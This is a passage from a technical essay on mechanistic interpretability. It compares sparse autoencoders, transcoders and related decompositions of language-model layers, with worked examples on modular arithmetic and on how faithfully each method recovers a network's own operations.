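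The essay uses chess as its example of knowledge with no corresponding feature. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, may prefer one move to another because a long search through possible continuations gave it a better average result. The program stores a number for the decision but may not store the reason anywhere. The author didn't expect to find an explicit search like this inside a language model, and used the example to show that a system can act on something it never represents. Defenders of the hypothesis can avoid much of this objection by defining "feature" more broadly, but then it is unclear what would count as evidence against the hypothesis. The author later thought that the essay had been too cautious and that the field had largely moved away from the strong version.

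### One circle, two ways to add

In modular addition, knowing how a network represents numbers does not settle which operation it performs on them. Modular addition is the addition people do on a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to do it with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks they examined most closely placed the numbers around circles, giving each number $a$ the coordinates $(\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$, where $w$ sets the angle between neighbours. The paper concludes that two of the networks used these circles differently.

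One network had ordinary attention, and Zhong and colleagues described its method as the "clock" algorithm, which earlier researchers had found in a similar network. It adds the two angles. For 10 and 3 on a clock face, these are 300° and 90°, and their sum is 390°, or 30°, which is the position of 1. To add angles given as coordinates, the network has to multiply activations by one another, because

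$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb.$$

Attention can do the multiplication. The other network's attention weighted both numbers equally whatever they were, so it could only average their vectors. Zhong and colleagues called its method the "pizza" algorithm. The average of the points for 10 and 3 lies about a quarter of the way from the centre of the circle to the edge, at an angle of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. This method needs something like an absolute value instead of multiplication, and ReLU neurons can compute that easily, since $|u|=\mathrm{ReLU}(u)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$.

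The two methods make different predictions about the score that the network gives to each candidate answer $c$:

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos w(a+b-c),\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor in the second formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero for opposite numbers. On a clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the pizza method cannot tell the two pairs apart even though their sums differ. Networks partly make up for this by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the second network's embeddings to a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%. The correct answer's score also depended strongly on $a-b$ in the second network and much less in the first.

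An SAE trained on the embeddings would probably learn the same kind of latents for both networks, covering each circle with latents for neighbouring numbers. A researcher could label all of them correctly without knowing whether the next step was a multiplication or an average. Even "double the angle" was at first only a name for a result. Zhong and colleagues ran all the possible inputs through the MLP and confirmed that it doubled the angle, but, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, this left open how it did so. That paper describes the MLP as carrying out a form of numerical integration.

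McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that the two networks used different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they looked at individual neurons in both kinds of transformer and in plain MLPs, and could describe nearly all of those in the first layer after attention as the sum of one wave in $a$ and one wave in $b$. They argued that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates and the groups together single out the correct one. The clock and the pizza would be two realisations of it. The paper compares them to two programs that use the same graph search algorithm, one written with a linked list and the other with a queue, so that their compiled machine code differs.

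Seven months later, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at the inputs to groups of neurons that share a frequency. In both the supposed clock and the pizza, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a filled disc, the shape that averaging produces. If the network had already added the angles, the points would have formed a ring. The paper concludes that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". A torus appeared only in a network built to keep the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of adding them.

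If Zhong and colleagues' critics are right, the two networks are no longer an example of trained models that share a representation but differ in their operations. Zhong and colleagues measured different patterns in the networks' scores and gradients, so something does differ, but it may be a matter of detail within one method. The circle is still compatible with both algorithms, and neither side used it to decide between them. Zhong and colleagues relied on the scores and gradients, and their critics relied on what the neurons receive after attention has combined the two numbers.

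### Naming a latent by its effect

Researchers could name an SAE's latents for what they do instead of for the inputs that activate them, and this might seem to turn the latents into operations. If adding more of a latent's direction to the activations makes the model start to write in French, they could call the latent "write in French", which sounds like an instruction. The training of some SAEs already takes effects into account. In end-to-end SAEs, the loss penalises changes in the network's final output when the reconstruction replaces the real activations.

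Effects are important evidence, and they answer part of the January 2025 argument, since a quantity that never influences the output is probably not one the network uses. But the direction that best indicates a quantity isn't always the best one for changing it. Suppose later layers read one feature along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). Pushing the activations one unit along (1, 0) raises the first reading by 1 and the second by 0.6. Changing the first alone requires pushing along (0.8, −0.6), which raises the first reading by 0.8 and leaves the second unchanged. So a latent named by its activating inputs and a latent named by its effects may have to be different directions.

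Being able to change a model's behaviour doesn't prove that the decomposition is right either. Korznikov and colleagues also scored their SAEs on causal editing, which tests whether researchers can use latents to make targeted changes to what the model does. The partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

Even a latent with a clean effect is a variable with known uses. Overwriting the number in a register also has effects, but they depend on the instructions that come next, and a complete list of them would still describe the register. Similarly, a latent's effect depends on the later layers and on whatever else is active, so the description "write in French" may be accurate in one context and wrong in another. The exception is near the end of the network, where a latent's direction passes almost directly into the scores for the next token, so "raise the score of this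 word" is a fairly stable description of what the latent contributes.

An operation also needs an input side, as in "when the text mentions Paris, write in French". An SAE's encoder computes each latent from $x$, but this doesn't supply the input side of an operation in the network, because the encoder isn't part of the network. It reads the activations at the same place where the decoder reconstructs them, after the network has produced them. Transcoders instead read the activations before a layer and predict what the layer adds, so their units could describe how the network computes that addition.

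## Transcoders and other units that map inputs to outputs

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but learns to predict something else. For an MLP that receives $x$ and adds $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ to the residual stream, the transcoder computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}x+b^{\text{enc}}),\qquad \mathrm{TC}(x)=W^{\text{dec}}z+b^{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1\right].$$

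A transcoder is trained to produce an MLP's output, $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$, from the MLP's input $x$, instead of reconstructing $x$ as an SAE does. The idea had been around for a while before Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explored it properly in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, training transcoders on language models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

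Because of the new target, a latent's encoder and decoder vectors belong to different places in the network. Its row of $W^{\text{enc}}$, the read direction, lies in the MLP's input space, and its column of $W^{\text{dec}}$, the write direction, lies in the space of what the MLP adds to the stream.

An MLP already has this form, so a transcoder is in effect a second MLP that does the same job with many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), who developed transcoders separately, ask in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* why a nonlinearity should be acceptable in the transcoder if it was a problem in the original MLP. They answer that sparsity makes the transcoder's units interpretable, which the MLP's own neurons often aren't.

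### One latent as a rule

Take a latent with read direction (1, 0), bias −0.5 and write direction (0, 2).

| Input $x$ | Activation | What the latent writes |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | (0, 3) |
| (1, 7) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | (0, 1) |
| (0.3, 4) | 0, since 0.3 − 0.5 is negative | nothing |

When the first coordinate is above 0.5, the latent adds twice the excess to the second coordinate. The condition comes from the encoder and the action from the decoder. If the first coordinate represented "the text mentions Paris" and the second "write in French", the latent would be the rule "when the text mentions Paris, write in French". An SAE latent with the same encoder could have the same condition, but its decoder would point roughly along the first coordinate, because an SAE is trained to reconstruct its input.

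Researchers tend to label the condition that activates a latent but not what the latent writes. Dunefsky and colleagues examined the passages that most strongly activated 50 transcoder latents and 50 SAE latents from the same layer of a Pythia model, in random order and without knowing which were which. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. That is reassuring about the conditions, but the passages don't show what a latent writes. To learn that, researchers have to follow the write direction to whatever reads it next.

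### Connection strengths that do not depend on the input

Tracing a feature through an ordinary MLP is difficult. Suppose researchers have an SAE before the MLP and another after it, and want to know which latents of the first drive a given latent of the second. The path runs through many neurons, each of which may be on or off. Researchers usually measure an earlier latent's effect by multiplying its activation $z$ by the derivative $\partial z'/\partial z$ of the later latent's activation, but that derivative changes with the input. The XOR network is a small example of this problem, since the effect of switching $a$ on depends on $b$.

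Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an earlier feature for Polish surnames that matters for a later feature on one input. A measurement on that input alone can't show whether an English surname would have worked as well, or whether the Polish surname feature is sometimes active when the later one isn't.

Now replace the MLPs with transcoders. Latent $i$ in an early layer writes its activation times its write direction, $z_i d_i$, to the residual stream. Later layers only add to the stream, so this term is still part of the sum when latent $j$ of a later transcoder reads it. Latent $j$ takes the dot product of the stream with its read direction $e_j$, and the share that comes directly from latent $i$ is

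$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j).$$

The first factor depends on the input, while the second is fixed and can be computed from the two transcoders' weights without running the model. (This ignores the rescaling that most models apply to the stream before each layer.) If the latent from the table feeds a later one with read direction (0.5, 1), the connection strength is $(0,2)\cdot(0.5,1)=2$. The first latent then contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3 to the second on the input (2, 0), and 0.5 × 2 = 1 on (1, 0).

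Dunefsky and colleagues start from a latent of interest, find the earlier latents that contribute most to it, and repeat this for each of those to trace a circuit back through the MLPs. Ge and colleagues call the fixed factor "edge invariance". If the main contributor to a latent is also active on a new input, one can expect the latent to be active again, unless something else now counteracts it.

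Multiplying the read direction with the vector of every token in the vocabulary also shows which tokens would activate the latent directly. For one latent in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*. Dunefsky and colleagues concluded from the weights alone, without any example passages, that the latent responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

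*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes two limits of the formula. A large contribution doesn't mean that latent $j$ becomes active, since that also depends on the other terms and the threshold. And the connection strength is a property of the transcoders, so it applies to the network only to the extent that they approximate its MLPs. The next section covers tests of how well this holds, including the finding in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) that many latents match single neurons while the rest vary more between training runs.

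### The interference objection

Even with a perfect transcoder, the connection strengths between latents can be misleading, because features in superposition overlap. Suppose the network represents "this is a question" along (1, 0) and "this is a legal text" along (0.6, 0.8), and a later latent detects questions by reading along (1, 0). An early latent that activates on legal terms and writes (0.6, 0.8) then has a connection of strength 0.6 to the question detector, although legal language has nothing to do with questions. Another early latent that activates on the word "why" and writes (0.5, 0) has a meaningful connection to the detector, but its strength is only 0.5.

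Shi and colleagues describe this as a mixture, in which the number includes a contribution from every overlapping feature in proportion to the overlap. They trace the argument to Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, who trained small networks to squeeze many features into few dimensions and then worked out the connections between the features. Some of these connections had no effect on the network's loss or made it worse. In one of their toy models, as in an earlier language model, useful and useless connections overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate them. Olah and colleagues ask readers to hold all of this with low confidence.

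A year later, Turner, Wu and Batson's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) provided stronger evidence from a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But on the direct path from the input token to the output scores, the strongest connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that connection affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. This path involves no transcoder, so the interference can't be an artefact of a badly trained one.

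A transcoder trained for the MLP had the same problem in some, but not all, of its latents. A latent for Chinese text had its strongest output connections to pieces of Chinese characters, as one would hope, but a latent for the ends of French and other European words had its strongest connections to Arabic script.

Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, latents and outputs turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million numbers. When Turner and colleagues removed the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output, the loss rose by only about 0.01, from above 3. But in a random sample, nearly half of the connections lowered the loss on average, so tens of millions would still have to be read for a one-layer model.

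A connection between two latents can have the same strength on every input without the network using it on every input, because the latents may never be active together, even if the connection is strong. Olah and colleagues write that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for working with attribution graphs, which show the contributions between latents on one particular prompt. The analysis then again needs an execution trace, which transcoders had seemed to make unnecessary.

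### Linear paths and writing to many layers

Plain transcoders also have a problem of fit. Suppose an MLP simply doubled its input, in a stream of 1,000 dimensions. Its output could change in 1,000 independent directions as the input changed. A transcoder with 32 active latents can follow changes in at most 32, however many latents it has in total. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear path around the latents,

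$$\hat{y}=W^{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W^{\text{enc}}x+b^{\text{enc}})+W^{\text{skip}}x+b^{\text{dec}},$$

and called the result a skip transcoder. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, replacing the MLP with a plain transcoder raised the loss by 1.23%, an SAE on the MLP's output by 1.10%, and a skip transcoder by 0.73%. Scores for how well a language model could explain the latents were about the same with the linear path as without it, and well above the SAE's. Results for plain transcoders have been less consistent. Shi and colleagues note that on one Google model they did worse than output SAEs at every layer tested, while Dunefsky and colleagues had found them as good or better on smaller models.

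The unit in a skip transcoder is still the latent. The linear path adds a single matrix that applies to every input, and Paulo and colleagues left the interpretation of that matrix to future work. In a stream of 1,000 dimensions, it has a million entries. This is a drawback for anyone who wants a complete list of units, because part of the layer's computation has moved from labeled units to an unlabeled matrix.

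Cross-layer transcoders address a different kind of waste. A feature written early stays in the residual stream, and several later MLPs may strengthen it, so that transcoders trained separately on each layer learn it again and again. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is a sum over all layers up to it,

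$$\hat{y}^{(\ell)}=\sum_{k\le \ell}W^{k\to\ell}z^{(k)}+b^{(\ell)},$$

where $W^{k\to\ell}$ holds the write directions from latents of layer $k$ into layer $\ell$. Researchers at Anthropic built *Circuit Tracing* in the Transformer Circuits Thread on this design. They swapped the MLPs of an 18-layer language model for a cross-layer transcoder and drew attribution graphs of the resulting replacement model. Shi and colleagues mention a chain of seven steps that turned into a single latent at the first layer.

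The unit is now a rule with one condition and several actions. This makes the graphs much easier to read, since a person tracing why the model said "Paris" doesn't have to pass through the same feature seven times. But if the network really does strengthen the feature in seven stages, the single latent describes the result of those stages and not their order. Comparing the replacement model's output with the original's on the same prompt can't reveal this problem. The graph for a prompt includes an error term for each token and layer that supplies whatever the transcoder missed, so the two outputs always match on that prompt.

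### Two dictionaries with few connections

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the MLP and changed the dictionaries on either side of it. They trained one SAE on the MLP's input $x$ and another on its output $y$, both of the TopK kind with $k$ active latents. With $s_x$ and $s_y$ for the two lists of latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x})+\mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat{y})+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}\right|.$$

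The last term is new. To compute the derivatives, one decodes the input latents, passes the result through the real MLP, encodes the output, and measures how much each output latent changes when an input latent changes slightly. These derivatives form the Jacobian. With 32,000 latents on each side, it has about a billion entries per token, but only the entries between active latents matter, and with $k=32$ there are 1,024 of them. This made the method practical, and training takes about twice as long as for one ordinary SAE.

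Farnik and colleagues got much sparser connections than with a pair of ordinary SAEs, and reconstruction was only a little worse. They also compared trained transformers with randomised ones, as Heap and colleagues had done for SAE labels, and could get much sparser connections in the trained ones. So the sparsity of the connections reflects something a network acquires in training, which did not show up in the average scores of SAE labels.

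The unit of interest here is the connection, as in "this output latent depends on these three input latents". A connection gives the source and destination of an operation but not the operation itself. For example, the earlier two-neuron network computes AND with output weights (0, 1) and the sum $a+b$ with output weights (1, 0), but when $a$ and $b$ are both on, the derivative of the output with respect to each input is 1 in both cases.

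The new term doesn't fix the problem of fused latents from the previous section either. Suppose an MLP passes colour and shape through unchanged. With separate latents for "red" and "square" on both sides, a red square uses two connections of strength 1, for a total of 2. With a "red square" latent on both sides, it uses one connection of strength 1. The penalty counts only the connections in use on each input, so the hundred fused latents get a lower penalty than the twenty separate ones.

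### A small linear map as the unit

A transcoder latent always writes in the same direction, and only the amount varies. This makes it a poor fit for computations where the right output direction depends on the input. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary update from Anthropic by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, reports that transcoders broke addition down into something like a lookup table, with a latent for "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)" and others for other sums. If the network places numbers on a circle, it may be doing something simpler than a lookup.

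Clock arithmetic is an example of the difference. Suppose the first two coordinates of the stream hold the hour as a point on a circle, $(c,s)=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, and the third is 1 when the model should add three hours and 0 otherwise. Adding three hours turns the point by 90°, from $(c,s)$ to $(-s,c)$. Since an MLP adds its output to the stream, it has to output the change, $(-s-c,\ c-s)$.

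A transcoder can do this with four latents, one for the positive and one for the negative part of each coordinate of that difference, two of which are active on most inputs. It can also use a lookup table of twelve latents, one for each hour, with only one active at a time. If write directions have length 1, the total activation is $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$ for every hour with the table, and 1.73 or 2, depending on the hour, with the four latents. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the table, even though the four latents would also work for hours and fractions of hours that never came up in training.

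Lindsey and colleagues instead replace the MLP with a sum of linear maps, each of which has its own switch:

$$f(x)=\sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\,U_tV_t\,x.$$

The function $\phi$ is zero on most inputs, as in a transcoder, so only a few maps are active at once. The matrix $U_tV_t$ has low rank, which means that it reads only a limited number of directions of $x$ and writes only to as many. In the clock example one map is enough. Its switch reads the third coordinate, and its matrix acts on the first two as

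$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For 10 o'clock, at 300°, the point is (0.5, −0.87). The map writes (0.37, 1.37), and the sum is (0.87, 0.5), which is 1 o'clock. The same map works for the other eleven hours. Such a unit has no fixed write direction, because what it writes depends on the input hour. Lindsey and colleagues call the maps purely computational and intend them for use with SAEs, which would supply the quantities.

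The different methods would probably describe the clock layer like this:

| Unit | Description |
|---|---|
| Transcoder latent | Twelve rules such as "if it is 10 and three hours are due, write the change from 10 to 1" |
| Skip transcoder latent | Much the same, since the linear path can't be switched on only when three hours are due |
| Cross-layer transcoder latent | The same twelve rules, each able to write to later layers as well |
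| Connection in a Jacobian SAE | Links from "10" and from "three hours due" to "the change from 10 to 1" |
| Linear map with a switch | "If three hours are due, turn the hour by 90°" |

The last description is the closest to an opcode, because it specifies the operation but not the hour it applies to. A transcoder latent is more like a whole instruction with its operands built in, so a new operand needs a new latent.

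In practice, a single map may well bundle several operations together, especially when its matrix has a high rank. The maps that Lindsey and colleagues trained on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, had ranks from 32 to 512. Their smallest set of maps reconstructed the layer better than transcoders that had taken up to 1,024 times as much computation, at the same number of active units. But a map counts as one unit however large its matrix is, so an equal number of active units doesn't mean an equally short explanation. Researchers found that the conditions that activate the maps, such as full stops or Spanish text, were as readable as those of transcoder latents, but the transformations were harder to interpret. Some seemed to add very little to what the features already implied. For example, a "France" feature fed into a "Paris" feature through a "France" map. A related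 design, the Mixture of Decoders from *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025), allows full-rank maps by letting them share parameters. Nobody has yet shown which of the two designs gives maps that are easier to name.

### Why attention is harder

All of these units describe MLPs. An MLP handles each token's vector separately, so a rule for it needs only one condition and one action. An attention head needs a rule with more parts, of the form "when this token has property A and an earlier token has property B, copy C from the earlier token to this one."

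The copying part is manageable because, once the attention weights are known, what a head moves is a linear function of the earlier token's vector. Dunefsky and colleagues extend their formula to cover this copying. The contribution of token $s$ to a later latent on token $t$ is the attention weight from $t$ to $s$ multiplied by a dot product that uses the head's fixed matrices. Ge and colleagues used the same linearity to study how GPT-2 small keeps track of brackets. A latent for "[" contributes to a feature active inside square brackets, mostly through a single head, and a latent for "]" suppresses that feature through the same head.

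The attention weight is the difficult part. Before the softmax, it is a score computed by multiplying the vectors of two tokens, so it splits into contributions from pairs of features, one on each token. With 10,000 features on each token, each head has 100 million pairs. The softmax then makes each weight depend on the scores of all the other tokens in view, so even a pair with a fixed contribution to the score has no fixed effect on what the head does. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread on a tool for visualising heads adds that heads are high-rank, combine two circuits and act across the full context.

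Ge and colleagues traced by hand how GPT-2 small predicts the "M" after the second "Web" in a sentence that contains "WebM" twice. The head responsible attends to the first "M" mainly because of one pair of features, "this token is Web" on the current token and "the previous token was Web" on the earlier one. It then copies the features for "M". This counts as an operation with three parts, but the researchers had to analyze a particular input to find it, and no transcoder latent corresponds to it.

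Attribution graphs usually fix the attention weights at the values they had on the prompt. Shi and colleagues point out that the graphs then don't explain why information moved from one token to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds this to the graphs by explaining attention patterns through pairs of features.

Researchers have also tried to build the equivalent of a transcoder for attention. The multitoken transcoder, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, gives each latent its own mixture of the attention patterns of the layer's existing heads. This helps show what information attention moves, but it doesn't explain the patterns themselves. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces a whole attention layer with thousands of small heads, few of them active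 at once, each of which writes along a single direction. Some are cleaner versions of known heads, including the kind that copies the "M" in "WebM". Why a model attends from one token to another remains poorly understood. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* notes that the tools for explaining this are missing, and looks for simple components in the space where the two tokens' vectors interact.

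## Whether transcoders recover the network's own operations

A transcoder latent can be read as a rule, but the rule describes the transcoder's computation, which may differ from that of the MLP it approximates. The MLP has fewer units, often a different nonlinearity, and no limit on how many units are active at once. Training pushes the transcoder to match the MLP's outputs on the same inputs, but not to compute them the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues object that this difference in functional form makes it hard to connect a transcoder's description of a layer with the weights and nonlinearities the network uses. A latent therefore doesn't show which of the network's weights to edit to change a behaviour, and the transcoder may handle unfamiliar text differently from the network.

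Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a description reproduces how a network computes its output, not only the output. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) says he underestimated how much more this matters for transcoders than for SAEs. On this view, an SAE with an awkward dictionary still describes what the activations contain, but a transcoder is meant to describe the computation, so it can be wrong about how the layer works even if its latents are readable and its error is small.

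Two sorting programs can use different methods and return the same list, but if one had to match the other's memory after every step, they would probably be the same program. A transcoder trained on a single layer is similarly constrained. It has to match what that layer adds to the residual stream, so its method can differ from the network's only within that layer. Olah's toy model shows that the methods can still differ there.

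### A memorised point

The layer in the toy model computes the absolute value of each entry of its input, using two ReLU neurons per entry:

$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, each entry is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. Olah trained a transcoder on this layer with a penalty that levels off for large activations and so roughly counts the active latents. The transcoder found the true solution almost exactly, with one latent for each neuron.

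Olah then made one input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, appear again and again in the data. The layer stayed the same, and it treats $p$ like any other input. But the transcoder learned an extra latent that computes

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b),$$

which is active on $p$ and writes $p$. The latents for the first three entries also rotated, so that they no longer responded to $p$.

An example with invented weights shows what the transcoder gains. It uses only the first three entries, each either 0 or 1, with $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$. The latent for the first entry reads along (1, −0.6, −0.6), and the other two latents follow the same pattern.

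| Input | Layer's output | Transcoder's output | Active neurons | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | 2 | 2 |

The transcoder handles $p$ with one latent instead of three. If (1, 1, 0) rarely occurs, errors on it add little to the training loss, and training selects the memorising version. A researcher who relied on the latents would wrongly conclude that the network has memorised $p$ and would predict the wrong output for (1, 1, 0).

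This happens only if the data repeat a point and the training rewards sparsity. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity reward, and found that their product determined whether the extra latent appeared. The latent formed even with 5% repetition, when memorising was only marginally worthwhile. Language models probably do memorise some passages, and a latent like this would then be correct. But it would look the same if the model had not memorised the passage.

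### Matching the derivatives

The two computations agree on the output at $p$ but not on how the output would change if the input changed a little. The Jacobian, the table of these derivatives, is for the first three entries

$$J_{\text{layer}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{transcoder}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the layer, each output depends on its own input alone. In the transcoder with the invented weights, each output depends on all three.

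Olah's proposed remedy is to add the squared difference between the Jacobians to the transcoder's loss. Computing full Jacobians would be far too expensive for a real model, but there is a shortcut. If $v$ is a random vector whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2=\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}v-J_{\text{TC}}v\|_2^2,$$

and backpropagation gives each product with $v$ cheaply. With this term in the loss, the memorising latent disappeared, though the latents for the three entries stayed slightly rotated.

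It makes sense to match the Jacobian rather than the weights, because different weights can produce the same layer. Reordering the neurons, or doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, doesn't change what the layer does. These changes also leave the Jacobian the same, since for a ReLU layer it is the sum, over the active neurons, of each neuron's write direction times its read direction. A match at a single input is weak evidence, as the example of the AND and sum networks showed, but the penalty applies across the whole training set.

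Olah names two weaknesses of Jacobian matching. A transcoder could achieve an artificially good match with latents that have very large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but have large derivatives. Also, if a network in superposition spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian has one large component for that feature and nine small ones left over from the others, and a good transcoder should not reproduce those nine. So a perfect match is not the goal, and nobody knows how close the match should be. Olah asks readers to treat the note like a few minutes of preliminary results at a lab meeting.

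The note also separates faithfulness from simplicity. Olah regards a transcoder that covers a curved set of values with many separate latents as harder to understand, but not false. Comparing Jacobians does not separate the two. If a layer turns the clock by 90°, the lookup table of twelve latents gives the right answer for every hour. But only one latent is active at a time, so the table's Jacobian has rank one, while the rotation's has rank two. By this measure the table is unfaithful as well as hard to understand, which seems right because it has no entries for times between the hours, such as half past ten.

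Cross-layer transcoders, which write to several layers at once, can diverge further from the network's own operations than the sorting comparison suggests. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a toy model of Boolean functions whose true circuit is known. The transcoder replaced the model's multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that still matched the model's behaviour.

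### A transformer with known units

A toy model can show that transcoders are able to go wrong, but it can't show how often they do on real text. That takes a language model whose computing units researchers already know. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built one. It has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and it learned to write from a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP computes

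$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)),$$

with 8,192 neurons, of which only the 8 most active survive on each token. The output is therefore exactly a sum of 8 known vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. The rows of $V_{\text{in}}$ and the columns of $V_{\text{out}}$ are the neurons' read and write directions.

These neurons are also much easier to understand than ordinary ones. One is active on the moral of a story ("learned a lesson"), and another on text about loud noises. On an automated interpretability test where guessing would score 0.5, they scored 0.866, against 0.605 for the neurons of an ordinary transformer that predicts text equally well.

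The researchers trained an SAE on the output of the third of the five MLPs and a transcoder on the same layer. Both had 8,192 latents with 8 active, the same numbers as the MLP. For each true vector, they found the learned vector with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities over all the neurons.

| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, relative to the size of the output | 0.038 | 0.010 |
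| Match to the true write directions | 0.465 | 0.709 |
| Match to the true read directions | none to compare | 0.564 |

The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and its match to the write directions was 52.6% better, even though its task is harder. The SAE's input is the same output it has to reconstruct. Korznikov and colleagues argue that having to reproduce the layer's whole behaviour rules out dictionaries that are only convenient for reconstruction. The transcoder also did better with 4 or 16 active latents and with two other sparsity rules.

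The result is especially bad for SAEs because the activations were exactly what an SAE assumes, sparse sums of fixed directions, with the right number of directions and the right sparsity. Even so, the SAE's match did not exceed 0.469 in any setting. By comparison, the closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a similarity of roughly 0.24 to a given vector.

The transcoder also fell well short of recovering the MLP's own rules. A similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45° between the learned direction and the true one, and 0.564 to an angle of about 56°. A transcoder with the MLP's own weights would have had no error, but training stopped at an error of 1% with rules whose conditions and actions both differed substantially from the real ones. Even the best setting, with 16 active latents, reached only 0.720 and 0.593.

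Two facts soften this result a little. About 3.5% of the neurons are almost never active, so no method could recover them from the data. The average also counts rare neurons as much as common ones, whereas the reconstruction error depends mostly on the common ones. A mixture of near-perfect matches and complete misses could produce the same 0.709. Even so, if someone treated the latents as a list of the layer's operations, many entries would be wrong, and they couldn't tell which ones from the reconstruction error.

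The test was also easier for transcoders in most respects than one on an ordinary MLP would be, because ordinary MLPs are not sparse and no setting of a transcoder's weights reproduces them exactly. It provides little direct evidence about large models, because the network is tiny and was trained only on children's stories.

### Neurons in disguise

Nobody knows the true units of a large model, but a transcoder can be compared with the model's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for 13 published transcoders of models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

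Most recent language models use a slightly more complicated neuron than the ReLU. It computes two numbers from the input, a gate $g=w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ and a second value $u=w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$, and its activation is $\sigma(g)\,u$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth version of the ReLU. When $g$ is large, this is close to

$$g\,u=\tfrac14\left[(g+u)^2-(g-u)^2\right].$$

A strongly positive activation therefore requires an input along $w_{\text{gate}}+w_{\text{up}}$, and a strongly negative one requires an input along $w_{\text{gate}}-w_{\text{up}}$. The neuron adds its output vector to the stream in the first case and subtracts it in the second. Shabalin and Piotrowski count the neuron as two units, each with its own read and write direction.

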